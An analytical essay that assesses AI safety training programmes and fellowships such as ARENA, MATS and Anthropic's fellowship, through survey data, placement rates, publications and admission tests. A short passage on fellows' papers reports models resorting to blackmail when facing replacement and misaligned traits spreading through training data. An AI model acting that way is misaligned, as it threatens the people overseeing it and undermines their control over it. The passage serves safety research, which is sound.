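| Subject or task | 8.0, before | 8.0, after | 7.0, before | 7.0, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network basics | 5.7 | 8.0 | 6.2 | 8.7 |
| PyTorch | 4.3 | 7.0 | 4.9 | 7.4 |
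| Interpretability | 3.7 | 6.3–6.4 | 3.7 | 7.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Evaluations | 3.7 | 7.3 | 4.5 | 7.9 |
| Building a DQN agent | 3.3 | 7.9 | 6.1 | 9.3 |
| Building a PPO agent | 2.9 | 7.6 | 5.5 | 9.0 |
| Designing an evaluation | 5.0 | 8.1 | 6.4 | 9.3 |

PPO is a standard method of reinforcement learning. The 8.0 cohort rated their ability to build a PPO agent 4.7 points higher after the course, but their general skill in reinforcement learning only 3 points higher. The difference is believable, because people who have built an agent know they have done it, while a week on the whole subject also shows them how much they have left to learn. But they built it with a partner and had teaching assistants on call, so a rating of 7.6 may not reflect how well they would manage alone.

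People can also change how they use the scale. Suppose a physicist who has read two papers on interpretability rates herself 5 before the course. By the last day she knows enough to see that she should have said 2, and she rates herself 5 again. The survey shows no gain, although she has learned a lot. Someone who underrated himself at first could gain three points just from finding out that everyone else was confused too.

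ARENA tried to check for this by asking participants on the last day how accurately they had rated themselves five weeks earlier. Most of the 8.0 cohort thought they had been about right, a sizeable minority thought they had rated themselves too low, and two people thought too high. In ARENA 7.0 the three answers were about equally common. A starting score that is too low makes the gain look bigger, so the average gains for 8.0 are probably a little too high. But ARENA didn't calculate corrected gains, and it asked only about the starting scores. The final scores may be less reliable, since people gave them at the end of five weeks they had greatly enjoyed.

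The scores are also a poor way to compare cohorts. The 8.0 cohort came from a larger pool of applicants and had more doctorates than the 7.0 cohort, yet it rated itself lower in most subjects at the start. ARENA thinks this is because doctoral students from other fields were especially aware of what they didn't know. If so, the scores partly reflect how modest participants were. A cohort that starts low also has more room to improve. The 7.0 cohort began at 6.1 for building a DQN agent, so it could have gained at most 3.9 points, while the 8.0 cohort gained 4.6.

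A short practical test would be much better evidence. ARENA could give participants a broken training program to repair on the first day and a similar one on the last, and have someone mark the repairs without knowing which day each came from. It could also offer the test to the 17 people across the two rounds who won a place but couldn't come.

### Ten weeks of study in four

On average, participants in ARENA 8.0 estimated that they would have needed 9.6 weeks to learn the material to the same standard alone. ARENA compares this with a five-week programme, but the 9.6 weeks cover only the four taught subjects and leave out the project:

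2.6 (basics) + 2.4 (interpretability) + 3.3 (reinforcement learning) + 1.3 (evaluations) = 9.6

By these estimates, participants learned 2.4 times as fast as they would have through private study, which saved each of them five to six weeks. The 7.0 cohort's estimate was almost the same, at 9.4 weeks.

Participants estimated that learning the evaluations material alone would have taken them 1.3 weeks, only a day or two longer than the week of teaching. Yet their self-rated skill rose more in evaluations than in any other subject. So a large rise in self-rated skill doesn't mean people needed a bootcamp to achieve it.

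The estimate for interpretability has fallen from 3.5 weeks in ARENA 6.0 to 3.2 in 7.0 and 2.4 in 8.0. Studying alone may have become easier, for instance because AI models are now better tutors. The estimate may also have fallen because some people in 8.0 covered less. They reported getting through only about half of the interpretability week's material, which would take less time to learn alone.

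### Jobs on the last day

On the last day of ARENA 8.0, six of 26 people had job offers, a placement rate of 23%, but all six offers predated the course. None of the other 20 had a job yet. Six were in a hiring process, eight were applying, five planned to apply later, and one planned to work in a neighbouring field. If all six people in hiring processes get jobs, ARENA could report a placement rate of 46%, though half of those jobs would predate the course.

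Two people said their hiring processes had started because they were based at ARENA's London office. ARENA calls them "counterfactual placements", which is premature because it doesn't report that either had received an offer.

ARENA listed none of the 29 participants in ARENA 7.0 as having a confirmed full-time job at the end of the course. Four were in a hiring process, one of them because of the course, and another 24 were applying or planned to. The remaining participant already worked part-time on alignment and didn't want to go full-time. The placement rate on the last day rose from 0% to 23% between the two rounds, and the whole increase came from people who already had offers when they arrived.

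Codesmith's figures suggest that the last day is too early to judge either cohort. ARENA could check on both after a year or two.

Participants in ARENA 8.0 rated their confidence that AI safety was the right field for them at 7.4 out of 10 before the program and 8.7 afterwards. Eighteen of the 26 said their career goals had shifted at least partly. ARENA points out that discovering the field doesn't suit them would be equally useful to participants. Finding that out in a five-week program takes much less time than finding it out in the first year of a doctorate.

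### ML4Good's eight days

Two of the four European camps that ML4Good (2026) advertised for September and October covered governance and strategy, so its results cover a wider field than alignment research. The camps have cost about €30,000 each, or roughly €1,500 per participant.

*Do AI safety talent programmes work* found that only two of 17 programmes gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims. This audit prompted ML4Good to publish an impact assessment in 2026. In the discussion below the audit, ML4Good said that its assessment gives a response rate, an estimate for alumni who didn't reply, and the full cost of each successful outcome. It also said that it chose its outcome measures before sending the survey, but after running the camps. The assessment had no comparison group, though ML4Good aimed to include one for its next cohort.

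As with AI Safety Camp's survey, the result can depend heavily on assumptions about people who don't reply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of 100 alumni reply and 20 of them have jobs in the field. The placement rate is 50% if the other 60 are employed in the field at the same rate, but 20% if none of them are. At €1,500 per participant, the cost per job is €3,000 in the first case and €7,500 in the second.

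Someone who has worked with ML4Good wrote in the same discussion that a camp of 15 is mostly for its three best participants, who may well achieve more than the other 12 combined. If so, a placement rate is a poor measure of a camp's benefit, and a survey that failed to reach two or three people could miss most of it.

### Short courses for doctoral students

American universities run similar courses for new doctoral students. Some last two days to two weeks, while others, known as summer bridge programmes, last four to eight weeks, about as long as ARENA. Feldon and colleagues followed 294 students who began doctorates in the life sciences at 53 universities in 2014. Of these, 48 took a short course in the summer before or after their first year.

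Each student submitted three pieces of sole-authored research writing, one from before the doctorate and one at the end of each of the first two years. Two experts with doctorates in biology marked each piece without knowing who had written it, scoring skills such as framing a hypothesis, designing an experiment and drawing conclusions from data. The researchers also checked the students' publications and surveyed the students about their confidence, their advisers and whether they felt they belonged.

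Feldon and colleagues made 115 comparisons between students who had and hadn't taken a short course. Chance produces a "statistically significant" difference about one time in 20, so we would expect about six even if the courses had no effect. They found two, or four when they adjusted for more of the students' background. All of these favoured the students who hadn't taken a course, and none remained significant once they corrected for the number of comparisons.

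The students were not randomly assigned, so the courses might have attracted weaker students, which would hide a benefit. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the analysis adjusted for earlier research experience, and some comparisons also adjusted for how well each student wrote before the doctorate.

People who take intensive courses usually praise them. Feldon and colleagues think this is because "they conflate the intensity of the experience with its effectiveness." People generally remember more when they spread their study out. In one experiment Feldon and colleagues cite, students who took a statistics course over six months did better in tests than students who covered the same material in eight weeks. Yet learners tend to feel that concentrated teaching works better, so ARENA's average score of 8.8 out of 10 for enjoyment is weak evidence that people learned much.

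### Does the result apply to ARENA?

The study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. With 48 people in one group and 246 in the other, a single comparison could reliably detect only gains of at least about 0.44 standard deviations, enough to lift an average student above two-thirds of their peers. *When Do Workshops Work?* (Word, 2017), a reply on behalf of an organisation that runs two-day coding workshops, adds that the courses probably had different aims. If one course improved its students' writing and another their statistics, combining their results could make both look ineffective.

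The study also didn't measure programming directly, in either its marking scheme or its questionnaire about research skills, although 23 of the 48 students had taken a course that covered it. ARENA mostly teaches people to build and test things in code, so a similar study of ARENA could miss what it does best. It could also miss any effect on whether people stay in science, because the 23 students who left their doctoral programmes also dropped out of the study.

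The most important difference may be that the people in Feldon's study who didn't take a short course still had two years of doctoral training, which probably taught them many of the same things. Word argues that that training could hide the benefit of a short course that would have been useful by itself. Feldon and colleagues describe a similar pattern among new college students in Texas. Those who attended a summer programme were slightly more likely to pass their first maths and writing courses, but the difference was no longer significant after two years.

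An ARENA graduate who goes straight into a long fellowship could lose their lead over the other fellows in the same way. A physicist who returns to a department where nobody works on interpretability may keep their lead but could also forget much of what they learned. *The Otolaryngology boot camp*, a review of short courses for trainee ear, nose and throat surgeons, found that the courses help in the first six months but their lasting effects are uncertain.

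How much a bootcamp teaches may also depend on who attends. Feldon and colleagues cite evidence that doctoral students improve little at designing experiments or analysing data until they can use the literature and form a testable hypothesis. Many of ARENA's participants have research training and can presumably do both already. A recent graduate might learn how to examine a neural network's internals but still not know what to investigate.

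Word's own evidence is no stronger than ARENA's. In a survey of 530 coding workshop attendees, 77% said they were more confident with the tools, but there was no comparison group. Word accepts that a longer course with the teaching spread out is better where possible. Short courses are useful when there are too few teachers, when people can't spare months, or when a subject changes faster than university courses do. *An international consensus on effective, inclusive, and career-spanning short-format training* also notes that new technology makes older skills less valuable. This problem is unusually severe in alignment research, where, according to ARENA, leading methods can become obsolete within months.

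Feldon's study gives good reason to doubt that five weeks of teaching will make someone's research noticeably better two years later, particularly if they get other training in between. It gives much less reason to doubt that ARENA teaches people to build a reinforcement learning agent. The randomised trial of a coding bootcamp in Buenos Aires and Bogotá found that short, intensive teaching can improve practical skills like this, at least for a while.

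### Knowledge, motivation and contacts

ARENA asked its 26 participants for the most valuable thing they had gained. Eighteen named skills and knowledge, 12 named contacts, five named confidence and four named career prospects or direction. Some gave more than one answer. ARENA reports that skills and knowledge made up 46% of the 39 answers, but 69% of participants named them.

If knowledge is the main benefit, the research on spaced study suggests that ARENA should teach the same material over several months. Some participants would probably welcome a slower pace. About ten of the 26 criticised the morning lectures, most often because they felt rushed. The six who thought the course was too short mostly wanted more time to consolidate what they had learned, not more material.

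But a slower course might be easier to abandon, and several participants valued ARENA because it made them do the work. One wrote that its main benefit was that "it provided the structure and motivation for it to actually happen". Another doubted they would have learned even a tenth of the material alone. For people like this, the estimate of 9.6 weeks is misleading, because they would never have finished. Low completion rates in open online courses make that plausible, although people who pass a coding test and an interview are probably more persistent than most. A study group with fixed hours and a regular partner might provide much of the same structure fairly cheaply, without bringing anyone to London.

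Contact with researchers is harder to replace. ARENA shares an office with other AI safety organisations and fellowships, and participants rated being in that office 9.4 out of 10 and the teaching 8.7. They often said they learned most about the field over lunch and dinner. Feldon et al. found that short courses did not improve doctoral students' sense of belonging, but those students then spent two years among the same colleagues. By contrast, someone who returns from ARENA to a city with no alignment researchers has no other easy way to meet them.

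A single introduction can also lead to a job, even if the person forgets most of what they studied. ARENA could find out how much of its benefit comes from contacts by giving some narrowly rejected applicants a desk in the same office for five weeks, with the meals and evening talks but no teaching.

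## Where do fellowship alumni work, and what have they produced?

ARENA last surveys its participants on the final day of the course, too early to see whether they become researchers. MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes in early to mid 2024, roughly six months to two years after they finished. It published the number of replies and the response rate, and quoted alumni describing their own work, which makes this the best documented survey of fellowship alumni in the field.

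### Seventy-two replies

Seventy-two people replied, 46% of the alumni, which implies about 157 alumni in all. Of those who replied, 49% (35) were working or interning in AI alignment or control, and 29% (21) were doing alignment research independently. One person (1.4%) was working on AI capabilities, meaning work to make AI systems more powerful. MATS combines the first two groups and reports that 78% were working on alignment.

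The share among all alumni depends on the 85 or so who didn't reply. If q is the share of them who worked on alignment, the share of all alumni is:

0.46 × 0.78 + 0.54 × q

The share of alumni who worked on alignment is 36% if none of those who didn't reply to the survey did so, and 90% if all of them did. Neither extreme is realistic, but the share could be about 57%, which assumes that nonrespondents were half as likely as respondents to work on alignment. People who have left a field have less reason to fill in a form about their careers in it, so the true share was probably below the 78% found among respondents. If only a job or internship counts as working on alignment, the range is from just over a fifth to about three-quarters.

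MATS could have narrowed this range a lot by looking up the missing 85 people online, as BlueDot did for everyone it admitted to its 2022 course.

The 21 independent researchers are the hardest group to interpret. Someone with a job in alignment has persuaded an employer to pay for their work, but anyone can call themselves an independent researcher, even between jobs. One respondent was working on an AI Safety Camp project and had just finished an introductory fellowship elsewhere. Another had a postdoc on other topics and thought about alignment in their spare time. A third had been applying for safety jobs for years and found living on short-term grants too stressful. MATS doesn't say whether these three were among the 21. Across the whole survey, 39% said job recommendations would help them. Most of the 35 probably count as working alignment researchers, along with an unknown number of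 the 21.

In a later group, far more people were working on AI safety than had jobs in it. MATS followed up the 36 people who took its funded extension in spring 2024. Within five months, 61% were working full-time on AI safety, but only 6% (two people) were at technical safety organisations. Another 33% were doing independent research and 22% were pursuing doctorates, so these two groups probably made up most of the 61%. By December 2024, 17% had not found a job.

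### MATS's newer figures

In late 2025, MATS advertised that it had trained 446 fellows and that about 80% of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security. By spring 2026, it was applying the 80% only to alumni who had graduated before 2025, which left out at least a year of fellows. So 80% of 446, or about 357 people, may not be an accurate count of the alumni working in the field.

MATS now has 631 alumni and reports that 75% of those who graduated before 2026 work in AI safety or security, which is lower than the earlier figure.

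The drop from 80% to 75% could have happened without the programme getting worse, because recent graduates have had less time to find jobs. If a third of the newer group graduated in 2025 and the older alumni stayed at 80%, the average would fall to 75% if 65% of the 2025 graduates were in the field. Some of the older alumni may also have left.

MATS doesn't say, for either percentage, how it found out where people work, how many it couldn't trace, or whether it counts fellows on its own funded extension as working in the field. "Safety/security" is also a wider category than the 2024 survey's "alignment/control". The 75% could be accurate, but the 78% from 2024 is easier to assess because readers can work out how wrong it might be.

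### A survey to use with care

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies. The only published breakdown covers 106 of them and is in an unsigned analysis that MATS used in redesigning its admissions. The analyst warns that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to respond.

Neither of the analyst's two sets of employment figures is usable. The first doesn't make sense. Added up across cohorts, it has about 95% of respondents working at AI safety organisations and about 81% at frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, so at least three-quarters would have to work at both. A safety researcher at Anthropic might fit both descriptions, but this set also has all 18 people in the newest cohort at frontier labs. The second set, in the accompanying text, gives a lower range for safety organisations, of 50% to 80% or more.

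The publication figures are more believable. Of the 73 respondents from older cohorts, 77% reported publishing something since MATS, compared with 36% of the 33 from the two newest cohorts. The gap makes sense if papers take a year or more to write and publish. About a third of all 106 respondents reported a paper at a leading conference.

The survey also asked how MATS had helped. The analyst concludes that connections and a stronger CV dominated and that alumni named skills less often, but the counts put skills first:

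| How MATS helped | Respondents |
|---|---|
| More research or technical skill | 32 |
| Stronger CV | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| Reference from a mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

The analyst may have combined the answers for CV, connections and references, which total 75 against 32 for skills. But one person could have given all three answers, so the 75 might come from as few as 30 people. In the 2024 survey, too, more alumni said MATS had improved their skills (49%) than said it had given them credentials that employers could easily recognise (38%). ARENA's participants also named skills most often. These results fit the human capital account slightly better than the others, although people may prefer to credit their success to what they learned rather than whom they met.

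### Nine fellowships on LinkedIn

*Where do AI safety fellows go?* covers more programmes than any of these surveys. Christopher Clay examined 647 LinkedIn profiles for it in summer 2025, including 218 from MATS and 118 from GovAI, which runs a fellowship in AI governance. Clay estimated that around 80% of alumni still worked in AI safety, mostly at nonprofits, but called the figure a rough guide. Clay had extracted the data quickly with AI tools and then used personal judgement to decide whose work counted as AI safety.

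The sample may overrepresent alumni who stayed in AI safety, because someone who leaves for a bank has little reason to keep the fellowship on their profile. Clay thought the sample covered a third to a half of all alumni, and a commenter noted that MATS alone claimed 446 fellows, about twice the number Clay had found. If nobody outside the sample worked in AI safety, the share of all alumni working in the field would be between 27% and 40%.

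That is far too pessimistic, but the size of the field suggests that 80% is too high. If 647 people are a third to a half of all fellows, there are about 1,300 to 1,900 fellows in total, and 80% of them is roughly 1,000 to 1,550 people. Yet *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that the whole field had about 1,100 full-time workers, 600 of them in technical research. Many people entered the field by other routes, so fellowship alumni can't make up all of it. Probably the fellows missing from LinkedIn have left much more often, and Clay also counted work that the other estimate omits. The estimate of technical researchers adds up staff at known organisations, so it may miss people who work alone. Some of the people in Clay's sample were also still on their fellowships.

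Clay was surprised that 72 people (11.1%) had gone on to another fellowship, since all nine programmes should be able to lead directly to a job. Of ERA's fellows, 20.2% did another fellowship afterwards and 9.5% had done one before, compared with 6.9% after and 15.1% before for MATS, so ERA appears to be an earlier step for many people.

One commenter found that about 10% of each MATS cohort had already done MATS, and compared them to students who take several internships before graduating. Another wondered how many people return mainly for the money and would do better with a grant. There are probably repeat fellows of both kinds. They can inflate a placement rate, because a survey that reaches someone in the middle of a second fellowship will probably count them as working in AI safety, even if they have nothing to go to three months later.

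### Anthropic, LASR Labs and Talos

Anthropic knows which fellows it hired without having to survey them. It started its fellowship in March 2025 as a pilot planned for 10 to 15 people. It later advertised that over 40% of the first cohort had joined full-time, according to a job-board copy of its announcement. If the pilot was the planned size, that means about five to seven people. In another advertisement, Anthropic wrote that over 40% of fellows had received a full-time offer, which could include people who turned the offer down.

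More than 200 people have now taken part, and Anthropic reports that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined it to work full-time on AI safety. The fall from 40% to 35% means very little, because if five of the 12 people in the first cohort were hired, the true rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 72%. It is more impressive that Anthropic has kept the rate above a third while expanding the programme more than tenfold.

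The 35% counts only full-time jobs at Anthropic, so it isn't directly comparable to MATS's 75%. Anthropic says, without giving a number, that it has helped many more fellows into safety work elsewhere. The total share working in AI safety must therefore be higher than 35%, perhaps much higher.

LASR Labs reports the highest figure, saying that 90% of its past participants "have gone on to work in AI safety/security", but it doesn't say how many alumni it has or how it traced them. Its wording could also include people who no longer work in the field, whereas MATS counts people who work in it now. The employers LASR names include Apollo Research, which does technical research, but also Coefficient Giving, which funds AI safety work.

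Talos Network trains people for AI policy jobs in Europe. Its fundraising appeal, *Support Talos*, reports that 58 of the network's 83 alumni from 2022 to 2025 (70%) moved into roles contributing directly to AI policy and safety. It doesn't say whether those roles include the six-month paid placements that Talos arranges at a cost of €20,000 each. The appeal also mentions a network of more than 100 alumni, so the 83 may leave out some recent fellows. The jobs it lists are mostly in government and think tanks, so the 70% figure is almost no evidence about alignment research.

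| Source | Who is in the total | Share | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, 2024 | 72 who replied, of about 157 | 78% | Alignment work, including independent research |
| MATS, spring 2026 | Graduates from before 2025 | 80% | Work in AI safety or security |
| MATS, summer 2026 | Graduates from before 2026 | 75% | Work in AI safety or security |
| *Where do AI safety fellows go?* | 647 LinkedIn profiles | About 80% | AI safety, in Clay's judgement |
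| Anthropic, 2026 | Fellows from past cohorts | Over 35% | Full-time safety jobs at Anthropic |
| LASR Labs, 2026 | Alumni of previous cohorts | 90% | Has gone on to work in AI safety or security |
| Talos Network, 2022–2025 | 83 alumni | 70% | Roles in AI policy and safety |

### Papers and citations

Publications are easier to check than jobs because they are public. MATS reports that its fellows and alumni have produced more than 215 publications with over 17,000 citations, and an h-index of 59, meaning that 59 of the publications have at least 59 citations each. That is a lot of influential work for a young organisation.

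The total is about one publication for every three alumni. Most papers have several authors, so the share of alumni who have published could be higher than a third. In the 2024 survey, 68% of respondents had published alignment research during or since MATS. The most common type was a post on LessWrong, an online forum that many alignment researchers use (45%). Conference papers are rarer. Of the 36 people in the spring 2024 extension, 75% had released a paper, forum post or piece of code, and 57% of those (about 15 people) had work accepted at a conference.

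Publication and citation totals are a poor guide to whether fellows are getting better. In late 2025 MATS reported over 150 papers, 7,400 citations and an h-index of 37. Since then publications have grown by about 43% and citations by about 130%. Citations grew mainly because people keep citing the older papers as the field expands, so the total would rise for years even if new fellows published nothing.

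Anthropic originally wanted every fellow to finish with a paper as first or joint first author. Over 80% of the first cohort produced papers, and the figure for all fellows is now over 65%. Some of the most recent fellows may not have finished writing. Others may have worked on something that failed, which can happen even to good researchers.

Some of the papers have been important. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues had a model that preferred owls generate sequences of numbers, then trained a second model on those numbers. The second model came to prefer owls too, an effect they called subliminal learning. Misaligned behaviour could spread in the same way, even after the data was carefully filtered, but only if both models had started from the same base model. Developers therefore have reason to worry about training one model on the output of another.

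Another group of Anthropic fellows tested 16 leading models in simulated companies where they could send emails on their own and read sensitive information. Some models from several developers resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement or a conflict over their goals. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski released software that partly traces the internal steps a language model takes to reach an answer, so that researchers outside the large companies could study these steps too.

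Anthropic's researchers pitched the project ideas and supervised the fellows closely, so these papers are better evidence of the fellows' skill in carrying out research than of their research taste. The mentors on the subliminal learning paper included Samuel Marks and Owain Evans, both established researchers.

Anthropic cites fellows' projects, including subliminal learning, as evidence of "how quickly new researchers can contribute to the field". But Anthropic aimed the pilot mainly at mid-career technical professionals, so fellows who were new to alignment research may already have had research or engineering experience.

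Alumni meet a harder standard when they go on to choose research problems for other people. Marius Hobbhahn, a MATS alumnus, now runs Apollo Research and mentors MATS fellows. Arb Research gave Fabien Roger as an example of someone AI Safety Camp had diverted into the field, and Anthropic has since listed him as a possible mentor for its fellows. Nobody has published a count of such alumni. A count would be useful, and a programme could make one from public lists of mentors without surveying alumni.

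### Organisations

Hobbhahn's Apollo Research is the best-known organisation founded by MATS alumni, and he doubts it would exist without MATS. Others include Cadenza Labs, PRISM Eval and Timaeus, which uses a mathematical theory of learning to study how neural networks develop. MATS says its alumni have founded more than 30 initiatives and that 10% of alumni have co-founded an AI safety startup that is still active. That would be about 63 people if the percentage covers all 631 alumni.

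These organisations matter more to the field than you would guess from the number of founders, because they employ other people. LASR Labs lists Apollo among its alumni's employers, so one MATS fellow's career has helped create jobs for people from a different fellowship. A placement rate doesn't capture this, because it counts a founder the same as any other employed alumnus.

MATS's count of organisations includes only startups that are still active, so readers can't tell how many have closed. It also gives a two-person project that began last month the same weight as Apollo.

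### Do publications measure good research?

Someone who has published an alignment paper can do some alignment research, but where the paper appeared may not show how good the research is. A conference takes at least three months to review and publish a paper, which Hobbhahn describes in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* as "like three years in the rest of the world". Overworked reviewers increasingly use ChatGPT to do their reviews, so a leading machine learning conference has extended its rules against this. Many alignment researchers therefore post their work on a preprint server or LessWrong first, and some never submit it to a conference.

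Anyone can post on LessWrong, so if a respondent counted in the 68% has published only a post there, we know that they finished something but not whether an expert would find it useful. A thorough post may still contain more careful work than a short conference paper, and posts on LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum, often get detailed discussion within days.

Citations partly solve this problem, since other researchers have to think the work worth mentioning. They are less reliable in a small field where the authors mostly know and read each other. Transformer reports complaints from researchers in natural language processing that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability keep reinventing existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream conferences. A reinvented method can still collect plenty of citations if the people citing it don't know the older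 work either.

A research area's popularity also affects how often its papers are cited. Many of the alumni in MATS's 2024 survey who planned to continue in research were interested in mechanistic interpretability. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in it "misguided", and in late 2025 Google DeepMind pulled back from some of its work on it. Hendrycks could be wrong, and DeepMind's decision doesn't make the earlier papers bad. But a fellow who entered the most popular area of 2023 had a better chance of being cited than an equally good one who chose a neglected problem that may have mattered more.

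Publication counts can also make good researchers look unproductive. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff checks papers before release, and that people avoid projects they don't expect to get cleared. An alumnus who joins a safety team at such a company could publish less while doing more useful work. MATS, which is recruiting experienced researchers for a new residency, says that many of its strongest candidates have done their best work in confidence or never published it.

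Another measure is whether anyone uses the research. One Anthropic fellow developed a way to respond quickly to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. From only a handful of examples, the method could block whole classes of similar attacks. Anthropic says it became a key part of the protections on its more dangerous models. This is stronger evidence of practical value than a citation, because a company that would be harmed if the method failed chose to rely on it. But this measure would miss theoretical work that might matter in ten years.

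The fairest test would probably be to have experts grade alumni's work without knowing who wrote it, as Feldon and colleagues did with doctoral students. A programme could ask each alumnus for their best work, published or not, from two years after the fellowship and mix it with work by doctoral students at the same stage. Graders would need to judge the choice of question as well as the execution. They might recognise some of the papers and would certainly disagree about which questions matter, but their grades would still be more informative than a count of papers.

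### Does a capabilities job count as failure?

Only one of the 72 respondents in MATS's 2024 survey said they worked on capabilities. In a later correction, MATS listed three such alumni, two of whom had replied after it compiled its statistics. Counting them gives three out of 74, or 4%. The true share could be higher, since people who have gone to build more powerful AI may be less willing to tell a safety programme about it.

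The three people's descriptions of their jobs are more informative than the percentage. One worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. Another, also at Anthropic, worked on both alignment and pretraining. The third was involved with startups meant to improve AI safety, which most people would not call capabilities work.

Clay estimated that about 4.5% of the fellows in the LinkedIn sample, or around 30 people, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. Some of them presumably work in areas such as policy or operations rather than capabilities research, but the estimate also leaves out capabilities researchers at smaller companies. A MATS representative has since said that about eight of its alumni work in safety for every one in capabilities. If 75% of alumni work in safety, then about 9% work in capabilities, several times the share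 in the 2024 survey.

A person who does only capabilities work isn't a working alignment researcher, so an alignment placement rate shouldn't count them. Some people in AI safety think such work also makes things worse, because faster progress leaves less time to make powerful systems safe. AI Safety Camp's organisers take this view of jobs at OpenAI.

The usual reply is that each new person makes a bigger difference to safety because the field is so small. If 12,000 people work on capabilities and 600 on technical safety, one more researcher increases the size of the safety field by 20 times the percentage that they would increase the capabilities field. On this reasoning, a programme that sends eight people into safety for every one into capabilities does far more good than harm.

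But this assumes that the relative size of the two fields is what matters. If a capabilities researcher brings dangerous systems closer by even a few days, everyone working on safety loses those days, however large the safety field is. The harm then depends largely on how much one person can speed up a company that already employs thousands. A typical engineer probably makes hardly any difference, but an exceptional one could make more, and the fellowships try to admit exceptional people. The harm also depends on whether that person would have taken the same job without the fellowship. If so, the fellowship did no harm.

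The boundary between the two kinds of work is also blurred, so reasonable people could classify the same job at Anthropic differently. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it a better product, and one of the Anthropic fellows' projects was a method of training models on a description of how they should behave. MATS's correction quotes each person's description of their own work, so a reader who disagrees with a label can redo the count.

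## Can programmes tell in advance who will do good research?

The better MATS is at recognising future researchers from their applications, the more of its alumni's success may be due to selection rather than training. If MATS often guesses wrong, it turns away people who would have done well. Frequent mistakes would also make applicants just above and just below the cutoff more alike, so comparing the two groups would give a more credible estimate of the programme's effect.

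A programme might also reliably reject applicants who have no chance of doing good research, but choose almost at random among the strongest few hundred.

### How MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows

MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications. In summer 2025, it accepted 4.3% of everyone who started an application and about 7% of those who completed every stage. The rate was 5.7% in summer 2026, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, but that figure may not use the same denominator as any of the earlier ones.

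The 2026 process had three stages:

1. A language model screened 2,203 applications and removed those that clearly fell short, leaving 1,991.
2. A language model then graded the remaining applicants' materials. On the empirical track, for people who run experiments, research skill made up 50% of the score, technical skill 35% and soft skills 15%. After this stage 804 people remained.
3. Mentors reviewed the people who had applied to work with them, often with an interview or a test. They ranked 189 applicants they would accept. MATS made offers to 126 of these and put 63 on a waiting list.

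About 1,400 people therefore dropped out before any mentor reviewed them, mostly because of grades from a language model.

The best evidence on whether this selection works is in MATS (2026), the unsigned analysis, dated 10 May, that also breaks down the 2025 alumni survey. It is on a different website from MATS's own, and MATS doesn't appear to have confirmed it publicly. It is probably genuine, because it contains mentors' ratings and other records that an outsider could hardly have obtained, and its numbers of fellows and mentors for that summer roughly match those MATS gives.

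An AI system probably did much of the analysis. One part of it, MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*, mentions a type of file that programmers use to give Claude instructions.

### A coding test that predicted admission but not performance

Applicants to the three MATS cohorts before summer 2026 took a coding test from the company CodeSignal. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares their scores with whether they got in and how highly mentors later rated those who became fellows.

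For admission, it uses the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen admitted applicant scored higher than a randomly chosen rejected one. The AUC is 0.5 if the test does no better than a coin toss and 1 if every admitted applicant outscored every rejected one. For mentors' ratings, it uses a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when higher scores go with neither higher nor lower ratings.

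| Cohort | Applicants with a score | AUC for admission | Fellows with a rating | Correlation with mentors' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 499 | 0.71 | 57 | −0.11 |
| 8 | 894 | 0.70 | 70 | −0.18 |
| 9 | 924 | 0.78 | 71 | +0.02 |

The scores predicted admission because MATS considered them when choosing these cohorts. But fellows with higher scores didn't get better ratings. The correlation between scores and ratings, averaged across the three cohorts, is about −0.09, with a 95% range of roughly −0.23 to 0.05.

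As well as research, the ratings cover commitment to the mission and knowledge of AI safety, which a coding test was unlikely to predict. But the test's correlations with mentors' scores for carrying out research were also close to zero, between −0.09 and −0.04. The analysis concludes that MATS should drop the test or give it less weight.

### Why a good test can look useless

That conclusion may be too strong, because only people who got in have ratings. Suppose every extra 10 points on a test adds one point, on average, to a fellow's rating, and luck moves the rating by up to two points either way. Among applicants who score from 20 to 100, the test accounts for rating differences of up to eight points, so it is clearly useful for predicting ratings. If a programme admits only those who score above 90, the test accounts for a difference of at most one point among its fellows, and luck will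 mostly hide that difference.

Statisticians call this range restriction. If r is the correlation among all applicants, and u is the spread of scores among those admitted divided by the spread among all applicants, the correlation among those admitted is:

r × u ÷ √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If a programme admits only the top 5% of applicants on a test, the standard deviation of scores among those admitted is about 37% of what it was among all applicants. A correlation of 0.5 between test scores and later research quality among all applicants then falls to 0.21 among those admitted, which is hard to distinguish from zero with 60 or 70 fellows.

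MATS didn't choose people on the coding test alone, though. Its AUC figures imply that the spread of coding scores narrowed by only about 5% to 15%, which would barely change the correlation. Adding several scores together probably matters more, because someone with a weak score on one can then get in only with a strong score on another. In an example from *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, a university admits the top 20% of 1,000 applicants on the sum of two measures. The measures are unrelated among applicants but have a correlation of −0.71 among those admitted.

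The same thing happens in basketball. *A ‘compensatory selection’ effect with standardized tests* found no significant correlation between height and success among 540 NBA players, although their heights ranged from 5 feet 9 inches to 7 feet 3. Height clearly helps, but a short player reaches the NBA only by being exceptional at something else.

MATS's data contain a sign of this effect. In all three cohorts, fellows with higher coding scores got lower ratings for commitment to the mission, with correlations of −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14. It is more likely that some weaker programmers got in because they were unusually committed than that learning to code makes people care less about AI safety.

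A rough calculation shows how much this could hide. Let ρ be the correlation between coding scores and performance among all applicants. Let a be the correlation between coding scores and the overall judgement that decides admission, and b the correlation between that judgement and performance. If the programme admits roughly the top tenth, the correlation among fellows is about:

(ρ − 0.8ab) ÷ √((1 − 0.8a²)(1 − 0.8b²))

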